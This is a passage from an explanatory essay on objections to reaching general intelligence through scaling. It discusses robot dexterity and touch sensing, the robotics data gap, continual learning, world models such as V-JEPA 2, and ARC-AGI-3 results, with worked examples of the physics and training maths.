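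But people's actions can show skills they aren't conscious of. Cyclists are unaware of how they steer, yet a sensor on the handlebars can record it. GEN-1 learned mostly from half a million hours of recorded handwork, and NVIDIA's robot model did better after training on more video of people. This improvement suggests that such recordings contain information relevant to practical skill.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the recordings contain only the results of practical intelligence, not the intelligence itself. But an apprentice carpenter is in much the same position, and learns the trade by seeing the master's hands and hearing a few remarks, without access to the master's nervous system. The apprentice does start with a similar body and years of experience using it, and also gets to practise. A robot can practise too, and each attempt produces new data, so Landgrebe and Smith would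 have to show that those data are also useless.

Their claim is more plausible if it means that recordings leave out some of what guided a person. Suppose a carer makes tea for the residents of a nursing home and adds sugar for half of them, because she remembers what each one likes. Cameras on her wrists record identical cups. A policy trained only on those images would get the sugar right half the time, and a million more hours of the same recordings would not help, but a list of the residents' preferences would solve the problem. To justify the word "ever", Landgrebe and Smith would need to name something skilled work depends on that no camera, sensor, written note or conversation could capture.

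If no pertinent data could exist, no machine could learn practical skill from recordings or practice. If cognitive intelligence also rests on practical skill, as they believe, trained systems could not reach AGI either. The robots' results show that pertinent data does exist, at least for simple manual tasks such as folding and packing, but not that current recordings contain enough for every job. A camera and a handheld gripper record hand movements but may miss how hard the fingers pressed, and a robot needs that information to tighten a screw without stripping the thread.

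## The objection from touch, hands and missing physical data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is mainly concerned with how hard the fingers press. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, he does not think machines are barred from practical skill, but he thinks robot companies are recording the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he predicts that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He calls the belief that humanoids will match human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

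Brooks mainly objects to the plan of Tesla and Figure to train humanoids on video of people's hands. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and the company trains its robot, Optimus, to imitate them. *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile by Fernholz, describes Brooks's habit of looking for an assumption that everyone in a field shares and then denying it. Here the assumption is that a robot can learn what hands do by watching them. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

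### What a camera misses about a grip

Brooks's best-known evidence is a pair of videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed only her fingertips, so she can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles. She fails repeatedly to pick up a match, straightens the ones in the box, gets hold of one, fumbles to turn it round and needs about four times as long.

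The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to stretching of the skin. Receptors called Meissner corpuscles pick up the tiny vibrations an object makes when it starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for length and tension.

A little mechanics shows why this matters. Two fingers that pinch a glass hold it up by friction, so each must press with a force of at least

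F = m × g / (2μ),

where m is the mass of the glass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures how well skin grips glass. For a glass of 300 grams and μ = 0.5, the force is about 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.3, it is 4.9 newtons. A person feels the first slip and squeezes harder. On video, a hand that presses with 3 newtons looks almost the same as one that presses with 5, so a robot trained on the video can learn where to put its fingers but has to guess how hard to press. With a steel bracket it can simply press hard every time. With a ripe peach it can't.

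Brooks is also sceptical about the hands themselves. Engineers have built human-like hands for decades, but he says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most factory robots still use two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, or suction cups. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper.

### Telephones, photographs and the lack of a touch recorder

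Companies that train on video often point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from large amounts of data beat rules written by experts. Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all of these cases. For speech, before any learning starts, they typically measure the sound 16,000 times a second, cut it into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and calculate the strength of each frequency band. Image systems arrange the stream of numbers from a camera into a grid, and the networks that made the breakthrough looked for the same patterns in every part of it. Language models receive text as tokens.

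Much of the technology for capturing speech and text was originally meant for communication between people. Telephone engineers worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear, and writing lets someone read a message long after its author has died. No equivalent exists for touch, so nobody can record what a watchmaker's fingertips feel and play it back to an apprentice. Brooks concludes that companies are trying to teach robots dexterity without first knowing what to measure.

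The history supports him less than he suggests. Google's Vision Transformer (2020) had much less built-in knowledge about images than earlier networks, but it matched or beat them once it had enough training pictures. Some speech systems now learn directly from the sound wave. Careful preparation may therefore mostly reduce how much data a network needs. But whatever the history shows, a network can learn to process a signal only if somebody has recorded it.

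### How much a robot can do without touch

Readers of the essay raised several objections, and Brooks answered some of them. One reader recalled that sceptics used to say the same about language. They argued that words refer to things, so a model that had only text would never master them, yet language models did. Perhaps enough video could make up for missing touch in the same way. The comparison holds to the extent that video contains traces of force, as text contains traces of the world. Video can show a cushion denting under a hand, or a fingertip flattening and turning pale. But a steel bolt shows hardly any trace of a finger pressing on it, and more video of bolts would not change that.

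Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks accepts the example but notes that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He can reach into a bag without looking, recognize several objects by feel and pull out the one he wants, which nobody could do without touch.

The match videos have a weakness too, because the woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and lost feeling in them only a few minutes before the test. One reader suggested that a robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals, such as infrared light or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he has no argument against such solutions. He claims that ordinary colour cameras, which Tesla and Figure had promised would suffice, will not make humanoids dexterous. That claim is much narrower than the title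 of his essay, and it leaves room for a dexterous humanoid with better sensors.

Even a robot without touch sensors usually has some information about force, because its motors report their positions. Many grippers behave roughly like a spring:

F = k × (x_target − x_actual),

where k is the stiffness and the x's measure how far the gripper has closed. Suppose the gripper should close by another 6 millimetres, but a glass stops it. If k is 500 newtons per metre, it is pressing with 3 newtons. π0.7 receives joint positions and camera images but no touch readings, and it still makes espresso and builds cardboard boxes. Cameras and motors are evidently enough for a good deal of useful work. When a reader suggested that motors could do all the sensing, Brooks answered that some of it has to be in the skin that touches the object. A motor registers the total force on a finger, but it is a poor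 guide to where the contact is, and friction in the gears can hide a slight slip.

He also questions what robots learn, not only what they sense. He suspects that people follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go, whereas a policy goes straight from sensor readings to the next movement. Robots with a separate planning model come closer to this, but their planners typically receive camera images every few seconds and would miss a slip that lasts a twentieth of a second.

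### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more worried about the quantity of data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with movement commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of amounted to about one year. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and questions only how long it will take.

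His estimate is easy to reproduce for text alone. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token is about three quarters of a word, and an adult reads about 250 words a minute:

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 250 = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ minutes.

That is 750 million hours, or about 86,000 years of reading without sleep.

Robot developers have since recorded far more than one year. By April 2026, Generalist AI had more than 500,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers. A year has 8,766 hours, so

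500,000 / 8,766 ≈ 57 years.

Goldberg pointed out that at one year of data per year, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT had. The gap to that total is still a factor of about 1,750. In late 2025, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or about 59 years' worth a year. At that pace, it would need almost 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data, but if the pace doubled every year, it would get there in the eleventh year. At 20 dollars per hour of recording, 100,000 years of data would cost about 18 billion dollars, which is a large sum even for a technology giant but not an impossible one.

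It is unclear whether 100,000 years is the right target, because reading time measures a person's effort rather than how much data a model has to learn from. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour, while a robot that takes 50 commands a second produces 180,000 commands to learn from. At that rate, Generalist's recordings would contain 90 billion commands, and the gap to 15 trillion tokens would shrink to a factor of about 170. That figure understates the gap, because two commands a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, whereas the next word on a page is often hard to predict.

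A robot model also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. π0.7 had already learned from web data what a peeler looks like. People need far less experience than either kind of model. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of what Generalist had recorded, and can do far more with a pair of hands. Evolution gave the 20-year-old a head start, and a sense of touch makes each of those hours more informative. If Brooks is right about touch, companies may close some of Goldberg's gap by making each recorded hour more informative instead of recording more hours.

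The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. A robot that welded the same seam for 100,000 years would learn only how to weld that seam, and Goldberg notes that factories save little of their robots' data partly because it is so repetitive.

Roboticists are divided. According to The Robot Report, researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarized the dispute in a companion article, in which some call for more data and others for traditional engineering. Goldberg had not changed his mind by January 2026. In the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg and Euchner (2026) discuss the data shortage as the reason robotics has had no "ChatGPT moment" and say it is worst in manipulation and dexterity.

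### Five ways to record more physical work

Developers have five main sources of new data, and they differ in what they capture.

| Source | Exact movements | Forces | Needs a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Yes | Partly, through the motors | Yes |
| Handheld or worn recorders | Yes, for the tool | Rarely | No |
| Ordinary video | Only as an estimate | No | No |
| Simulation | Yes | Calculated, often inaccurately | No |
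| Robots at work | Yes | If the robot has the sensors | Yes |

Teleoperation gives the cleanest match between what a robot sees and how it moves. Goldberg compares it to puppetry, which takes skill and patience. Each hour of data also occupies both a person and a robot. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, says that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and work to a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. Towels and T-shirts can be handled despite these limits, which may be why they appear in so many demonstration videos.

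Recordings from handheld grippers usually leave out the resistance that the person feels. To address this, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove that holds a robot hand parallel to the wearer's own, about 10 centimetres away. When the wearer bends a finger, the robot finger bends too, and touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact with the object. The wearer feels the resistance in the joints, though not on the skin. Brooks considers this a step towards the right data. But every person who records needs a robot hand, which makes the method harder to scale up than plastic handheld grippers.

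Video of people is by far the largest source. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years, a third of his gap, although only part of it shows people using their hands. The difficulty is to recover precise movements in three dimensions from a flat picture. If a hand of width W spans w pixels in the image, its distance from the camera is

Z = f × W / w,

where f is a constant of the camera. With f = 1,000 pixels, a hand 80 millimetres wide that spans 160 pixels is 500 millimetres away. If the hand is really 88 millimetres wide, it is 550 millimetres away, and the estimate is off by 5 centimetres. A mistake of one pixel in w shifts it by about 3 millimetres. Software can use other clues to do better, but Goldberg warns that an error of less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it.

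Robots can still learn from imprecise video if they get their precision from another source. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported an experiment with π0.5 in which some parts of a task appeared only in recordings of people. For example, the robot's own data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed eggs being sorted by colour. Adding the human recordings nearly doubled the robot's performance on such tasks, but only if the model had first trained on a wide variety of robot data. NVIDIA's gain from human video is consistent with this result. In the egg experiment, the human recordings supplied the goal, but the robot could already hold an egg. The experiment is therefore encouraging for companies that want robots to learn new jobs from video, but it provides little evidence about whether video can teach a new kind of grip.

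Simulation can produce almost unlimited practice, and it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Goldberg considers it notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because the outcome depends on small deformations and surface friction that nobody can measure exactly. A robot trained in a simulator that sets μ to 0.5 will learn to hold the 300-gram glass with about 3 newtons, and will drop it when the glass is wet. Developers often vary the friction at random during training, so the robot learns to cope with a range of surfaces but may also learn to squeeze everything too hard.

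Google now uses a general model to speed up simulation. According to 易玉琴, Gemini 4 Argon can build a simulated copy of a real scene from camera footage and generate thousands of practice sessions under different conditions. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts and suggests possible causes. The researchers still need real recordings and demonstrations. Faster simulation does not solve the problem of unknown friction, but a model that detects robots dropping wet glasses could suggest the right correction.

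Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already earning money. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, about seven seconds per package. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help out. Waymo's robot taxis collect data in a similar way. Both companies combine learned models with what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one at a time. This makes a robot reliable enough to sell before it has learned much, and its recordings then help it learn related skills, as when Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them.

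Robots at work produce recordings of real tasks with real forces, and the customer pays for them. But a company cannot collect general-purpose data this way until it has general-purpose robots, and the jobs robots can do now are narrow. Goldberg calls stacking "very different from sorting", but both jobs consist of moving packages. Helping an elderly person put on a jumper is far less similar to either, and his essay does not show that robots could progress to it through a series of profitable jobs.

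### Tongs, bows and toolboxes

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that seems to contradict Brooks. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable VLA, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page, goes as far as to claim "human-level dexterity" with hands that have 22 independent movements. 易玉琴 gives these success rates, which she attributes to Google:

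| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Untying a bow | 0% | 70% |
| Closing a toolbox | 0% | 93% |

The improvement on the three tasks was not typical. Google tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent relative to the baseline, depending on the type of task. A rise of that size would take a 40 per cent success rate to between 52 and 80 per cent, whereas the rate for the tongs task rose twentyfold. The robot also worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that these are laboratory figures.

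The previous model, released in July, had much less even results. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, using a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. It closed a ziplock bag in 40 per cent of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent. The light bulb results fit Brooks's argument well. To take a bulb out, a robot only has to keep turning it, whereas a person screwing one in feels the threads catch and backs off if they cross. But the bulb also makes the socket hard to see, so poor vision could explain the difference too.

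Gemini Robotics 2.5 has also worked on car production lines in Hungary and Germany, where the humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 per cent success rate. Google presented this as a proof of concept and, as 凤凰网 notes, did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted. It is not yet the profitable deployment that Brooks put more than ten years away. Brackets are also rigid and hard to damage, so a robot can hold them firmly without feeling them.

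What the results mean for Brooks's argument depends on what the robot could sense, but Google DeepMind's product page mentions neither touch sensors nor the amount of training data. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) identifies the five-fingered hand that the July model used as the SharpaWave, which its maker sells with touch sensors in the fingertips. This does not show that either model used the sensors' readings, and the new model can also run on a robot with two-fingered grippers.

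There is similarly little information about the data. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, the maker of Apollo, says the robot improved markedly in a few weeks of further training and maintained its performance when it moved to the real production line. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that a smaller model in the same family could adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Neither statement gives the number of demonstrations used in training for the tongs or bow tasks.

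If the robot used only cameras and motor positions, its success with tongs and bows would show that vision lets robots do more delicate work than Brooks expected. If it used touch, the results would support his view that robots need touch, but would suggest that he was too pessimistic about how soon they would have it. Either way, none of the three tasks requires a robot to work by feel, because the pastry, the bow and the lid are all in plain view.

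A fair test would train two versions of one model on the same demonstrations, one with touch readings and one without. Switching off the sensors in a finished robot would be less informative, because the robot would have learned to rely on them, as the woman with the matches relied on touch before the anaesthetic. Both versions would then look for keys, first in an open drawer and then at the bottom of a bag that hides the hand from every camera. If Brooks is right, the difference should be small with the drawer and very large with the bag. If the version without touch also did well on jobs such as screwing in bulbs and lighting matches, companies could reasonably go on training mostly on video and use robots with better touch sensors for tasks like searching the bag.

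## The objection that current systems lack lasting learning and a model of the world

A robot with excellent touch sensors could discover in the morning that a kitchen drawer sticks and forget it by evening. More training data would not help, because the robot's parameters stop changing when its training ends. Several prominent researchers think AGI is possible but that larger versions of today's models will not reach it. Richard Sutton thinks these models lack the ability to keep learning. Yann LeCun wants machines that predict how the world will change in abstract terms, rather than word by word or pixel by pixel. François Chollet wants machines that acquire new skills from as little experience as people need.

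### What Sutton, LeCun and Chollet think is missing

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton disagrees with the many people who read it as an argument for ever larger language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from August 2026, he says that language models first confirmed the lesson by absorbing the internet, but that methods that make better use of computing power will eventually beat them because the internet is finite.

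Sutton and his former student Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. Everything an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. For example, a robot's motors wear, and no dataset recorded in advance shows how a particular robot's wrist will behave after a year of washing dishes.

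For the same reason, they dismiss synthetic data, which developers generate with software when real data is scarce. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the echoes before they could simulate them, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for that. When the interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed answered that their engineers had to keep finding and correcting the simulator's mistakes. He thus concedes that the method can work but objects to the human labour it takes, which is a serious problem for a robot that is supposed to do hundreds of different jobs.

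LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta for many years and then left to start a company that builds world models. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, sets machines the goal of learning "to understand the world and learn to act largely by observation". A model that generates video has to fill in every pixel, including those that show each leaf on a tree in the wind. The leaves' positions are mostly unpredictable and of no use to a robot walking past. LeCun prefers a model that predicts only what is predictable, such as the trunk staying where it is.

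Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. By this standard, a robot that folds towels perfectly after 2,000 demonstrations may be less intelligent than one that folds them passably after one.

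### Why a deployed model stops learning

Companies have good reasons to freeze a model's parameters before they release it. Millions of people may use the same copy, so a change that helps one user could harm another. Any change also puts earlier safety tests out of date. Users can also train a system to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users had got it to post racist messages.

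There is also a technical reason, which The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* describes as catastrophic forgetting: new information overwrites what a model has already learned. A policy with only two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose the policy sets the force of a robot's grip, in newtons, with the formula

force = w₁ + w₂ × m,

where m is 1 for a mug and 0 for an egg. A mug needs 5 newtons. If both parameters start at zero and the robot trains only on mugs, gradient steps raise them equally, to 2.5 each, and 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.

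Now the robot trains only on eggs, which need 1 newton. The policy outputs 2.5, so the squared error is 1.5² = 2.25 and its slope for w₁ is 3. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls to 2.2. This improves the grip on an egg but weakens the grip on a mug to 4.7 newtons. After enough steps, w₁ reaches 1, and the robot grips eggs correctly but holds a mug with only 3.5 newtons. A full mug may slip, although nobody trained the robot to hold mugs more loosely.

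The formula can represent both skills, since w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4 would give 1 newton for an egg and 5 for a mug. Training on a mixture of eggs and mugs finds those values, but training on eggs alone does not, because the error then contains no information about mugs. In a model with billions of parameters, most skills share parameters in this way, and a robot in somebody's home does not store its entire training set to mix with new examples.

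Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta gave networks one task after another and found that ordinary training gradually lost its effect. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network to random values so they can learn.

Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with related ideas. *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, outlines a design in which every component learns continually, each parameter has its own step size and the agent keeps constructing new features. In the example of the mug and the egg, a tiny step size for w₁ would protect the grip on mugs. The agent could then create a third parameter that affects only eggs and set it to −1.5, which gives the egg 2.5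 − 1.5 = 1 newton and leaves the mug at 5. This is easy with two objects, but hard when an agent must work out by itself which of a billion parameters to protect. The published demonstrations of continual backpropagation used networks far smaller than today's language models.

Sutton expects people to copy an experienced robot and let each copy keep learning, rather than have every robot start from nothing. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel says the strongest version of the case against language models is that they cannot learn on the job, so some new architecture will have to replace them however large they get. Whether that follows depends on how much a system can learn on the job without changing its parameters.

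### Robots that keep notes

The most direct substitute for lasting learning is a longer context. GEN-1.5's context holds 30 seconds, long enough for a demonstration but not for a work shift. Suppose a robot takes one image a second from each of four cameras and the model turns each image into 256 tokens. An eight-hour shift would produce about 29 million tokens, which the model would have to process within a fraction of a second to choose its next movement.

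Physical Intelligence's answer is a system called Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, which Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) describe in *MEM*. It stores the last few seconds as video and everything earlier as a short written note. Two policies divide the work:

next instruction, new note = high-level policy(current images, old note, goal)

movements = low-level policy(recent images, next instruction, goal).

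For example, after the robot picks up a bowl, the note "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter" might be updated to mention the bowl too. To produce training notes, the researchers gave a language model a list of the steps in each recording, including whether each step had succeeded, and told it to keep only what the robot would still need. The model could shorten a description of three bowls of different colours to "three bowls".

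Shortening the notes saves time and makes the robot more reliable. People who record demonstrations rarely fail at the same step several times in a row, but robots do. A complete log such as "pick up bowl, pick up bowl, pick up bowl" is therefore unlike anything in the training data, and policies that used such a log did much worse. A note that changes only after the robot has the bowl avoids this problem.

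The video part needed a different economy. If every patch of every image attends to every other patch, the number of comparisons for K images of n patches each is (nK)². Torne and colleagues let patches attend to the rest of their own image and, in every fourth layer, to the same patch at earlier moments, which takes about

K × n² + n × K²

comparisons. With 18 images of 1,000 patches, this cuts the number from 324 million to about 18 million.

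When a person hid an object in one of four drawers, a version of the robot without memory opened the right one 25 per cent of the time, the same as chance. It also guessed whether to add another scoop of coffee. With memory, the robot could do both tasks, and could spend up to 15 minutes cleaning a kitchen or collecting the ingredients for a recipe. Without the written part of its memory, the robot lost track of which steps it had finished, and without the video part it could go on washing the same plate indefinitely.

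Memory also helped the robot change its approach after a mistake, such as pulling the wrong side of a fridge door. But the developers had fine-tuned it on recordings of failed attempts followed immediately by successful ones, so it had learned in training what to do after that kind of failure.

The notes last for only one job, and Torne and colleagues leave memory that spans "weeks, months, or years" to future work. Written notes also store facts better than skills. A note that the left drawer sticks is easy to write and would help the next day, but a note to pull the drawer the way that worked on Tuesday would be useless to a policy that has no record of how it pulled the drawer that day.

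Programs can store some of what sentences cannot. Claude Opus 5.5 more than tripled its score on RoboDojo's simulated physical tasks by keeping notes and code as it practised, with no change to its parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark that a language model "doesn't learn at all anymore" once it is in use. Part of his objection remains, because the model has to find, read and organize its notes, and a year of them would be a lot to read before a simple task such as opening a drawer.

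### Retraining on the robot's own attempts

Companies can also collect data from their robots and retrain the model every few months, mixing the new data with the old to avoid most forgetting. Every robot of the same type can then use what one robot learned, whereas human apprentices can't share skills this way. The drawback is the delay. A robot that first jams a drawer in January may keep jamming it until April, and a company is unlikely to retrain a large model to fix one drawer. It could train a small add-on for each household and leave the main parameters unchanged, but someone would still have to check that the add-on was safe.

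Retraining works better if the robot's failures are useful too. Physical Intelligence's Recap method, which it presented in November 2025 in *π∗0.6* (2025), uses reinforcement learning for this. It trains a second model, the value function, to look at the scene and estimate how well the job is going. With a reward of −1 for each second that passes and a large penalty for failure, a value of −40 means roughly that the robot should need another 40 seconds. The method then scores each stretch of movement by its advantage:

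advantage = rewards during the stretch + value afterwards − value before.

Suppose the value is −40 and the robot spends 5 seconds turning a shirt the right way round. If the value is then −30, the advantage is −5 − 30 + 40 = 5, so the robot is 5 seconds ahead of the value function's estimate. If it tangles the shirt and the value drops to −45, the advantage is −5 − 45 + 40 = −10.

The policy trains on both the good and the bad stretches, which are labelled much like π0.7's recordings, but the value function supplies the labels. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, the method can therefore learn from demonstrations and from a robot's own clumsy attempts, and a company can repeat the cycle with new recordings. People also correct the robot during some attempts, and these corrections become training data.

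On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, Recap more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot learned from experience in Sutton's sense, but in rounds. It collected attempts while its parameters stayed fixed, then engineers retrained the model and the robot went back to work. The method allows shorter rounds, which would be closer to what Sutton wants, but the tests after each round would also have to be shorter.

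### Prediction without pixels

LeCun's proposal concerns what a model learns to predict. V-JEPA 2 is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which means that it turns both the visible and the hidden part of a video into lists of numbers, called representations, and predicts one from the other. Training goes like this:

1. A program cuts a video into small patches and hides some of them.
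2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches, x, into a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden patches.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the representation of the complete video, y, and the program compares the two at the hidden patches.

Assran and colleagues minimize the difference

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor and Δ tells the predictor which patches are missing. The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.

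If the encoder turned every video into the same list of numbers, the prediction error would be zero, but the representation would be worthless. To prevent this collapse, the program sends no gradients through Ē, which instead follows a moving average of the encoder's recent parameters. This stops training from simply shifting the target towards whatever is easiest to predict.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which contains no robot commands. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The predictor uses the current representation and a proposed movement to predict the next representation.

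To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. A planning program tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and looks for the one that ends closest to the goal. Real representations are very long, but suppose they had only two numbers and the goal were (10, 4). A sequence that should lead to (8, 3) is at a distance of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that should lead to (11, 0) is at a distance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the program chooses the first sequence. It then carries out one movement, takes a new image and plans again.

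Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories, using one ordinary camera and no recordings from either one. For longer jobs, they gave the robot several goal images in turn. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, an earlier model trained by imitation, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. Their system took about 16 seconds to choose a movement, while a planner that used a video generator took four minutes.

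Those results support LeCun's view that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching, and that not predicting pixels saves time. But moving a cup is a simple task, and π0.7 and GEN-1.5 do far more delicate work that they learned mainly by imitation. Robot developers are already adding world models to existing methods, and π0.7's subgoal images and Dream-1 show that prediction does not require a JEPA. It is unclear whether abstract prediction will beat generated video as both improve, but its fifteenfold speed advantage is a good reason to take it seriously.

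### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Chollet's objection is the easiest to test, because he has built tests for it. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, a system sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It gets no instructions and has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, so that training on a lot of text gives a system little advantage.

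Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The baseline therefore leaves out anyone who gave up, and a typical person would probably score below 100 per cent.

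In March 2026, when the test came out, the best verified AI score was 0.51 per cent. In July it was 7.78. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of 4 December:

| System | Standard set-up | Set-up with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

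In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the surrounding software deserves the credit for the near-perfect score of Astra's earlier version. The software clearly matters, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an older model. But the software contains no solutions to the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as people in the human test could.

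The September version of Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it solved a game. As Astra played, it wrote compact rules for how each game worked, in a shorthand it made up. Zeng and colleagues had older models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan, and reached 99 per cent on the public games. These programs are close to the world model LeCun asks for, except that general language models wrote them in code.

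Cheaper systems can do much of this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an openly available model on a single processor without internet access and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. It used files to store reusable scripts, confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and did not train on the test games.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". A year later, the gap that ARC-AGI-3 measured has closed, mostly through stronger models and better ways of keeping what they learn during a game. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its next benchmark, due in early 2027, will test the ability to invent new ideas. For robots, the fixed rules are the bigger limitation. An action in the game always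 has the same effect, so one careful observation can be enough to learn a rule, but a robot would need many to learn that a drawer sticks on damp days.

### How many researchers expect scaling to be enough

Doubts about scaling were common among AI researchers before these results. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents had not seen the models or robots of 2026. Their answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Two people could agree that robots need written memory, practice in rounds and learned world models, but one who thinks scaling alone will fail could regard these as the missing ingredients, while one at Physical Intelligence could regard them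 as ordinary engineering.

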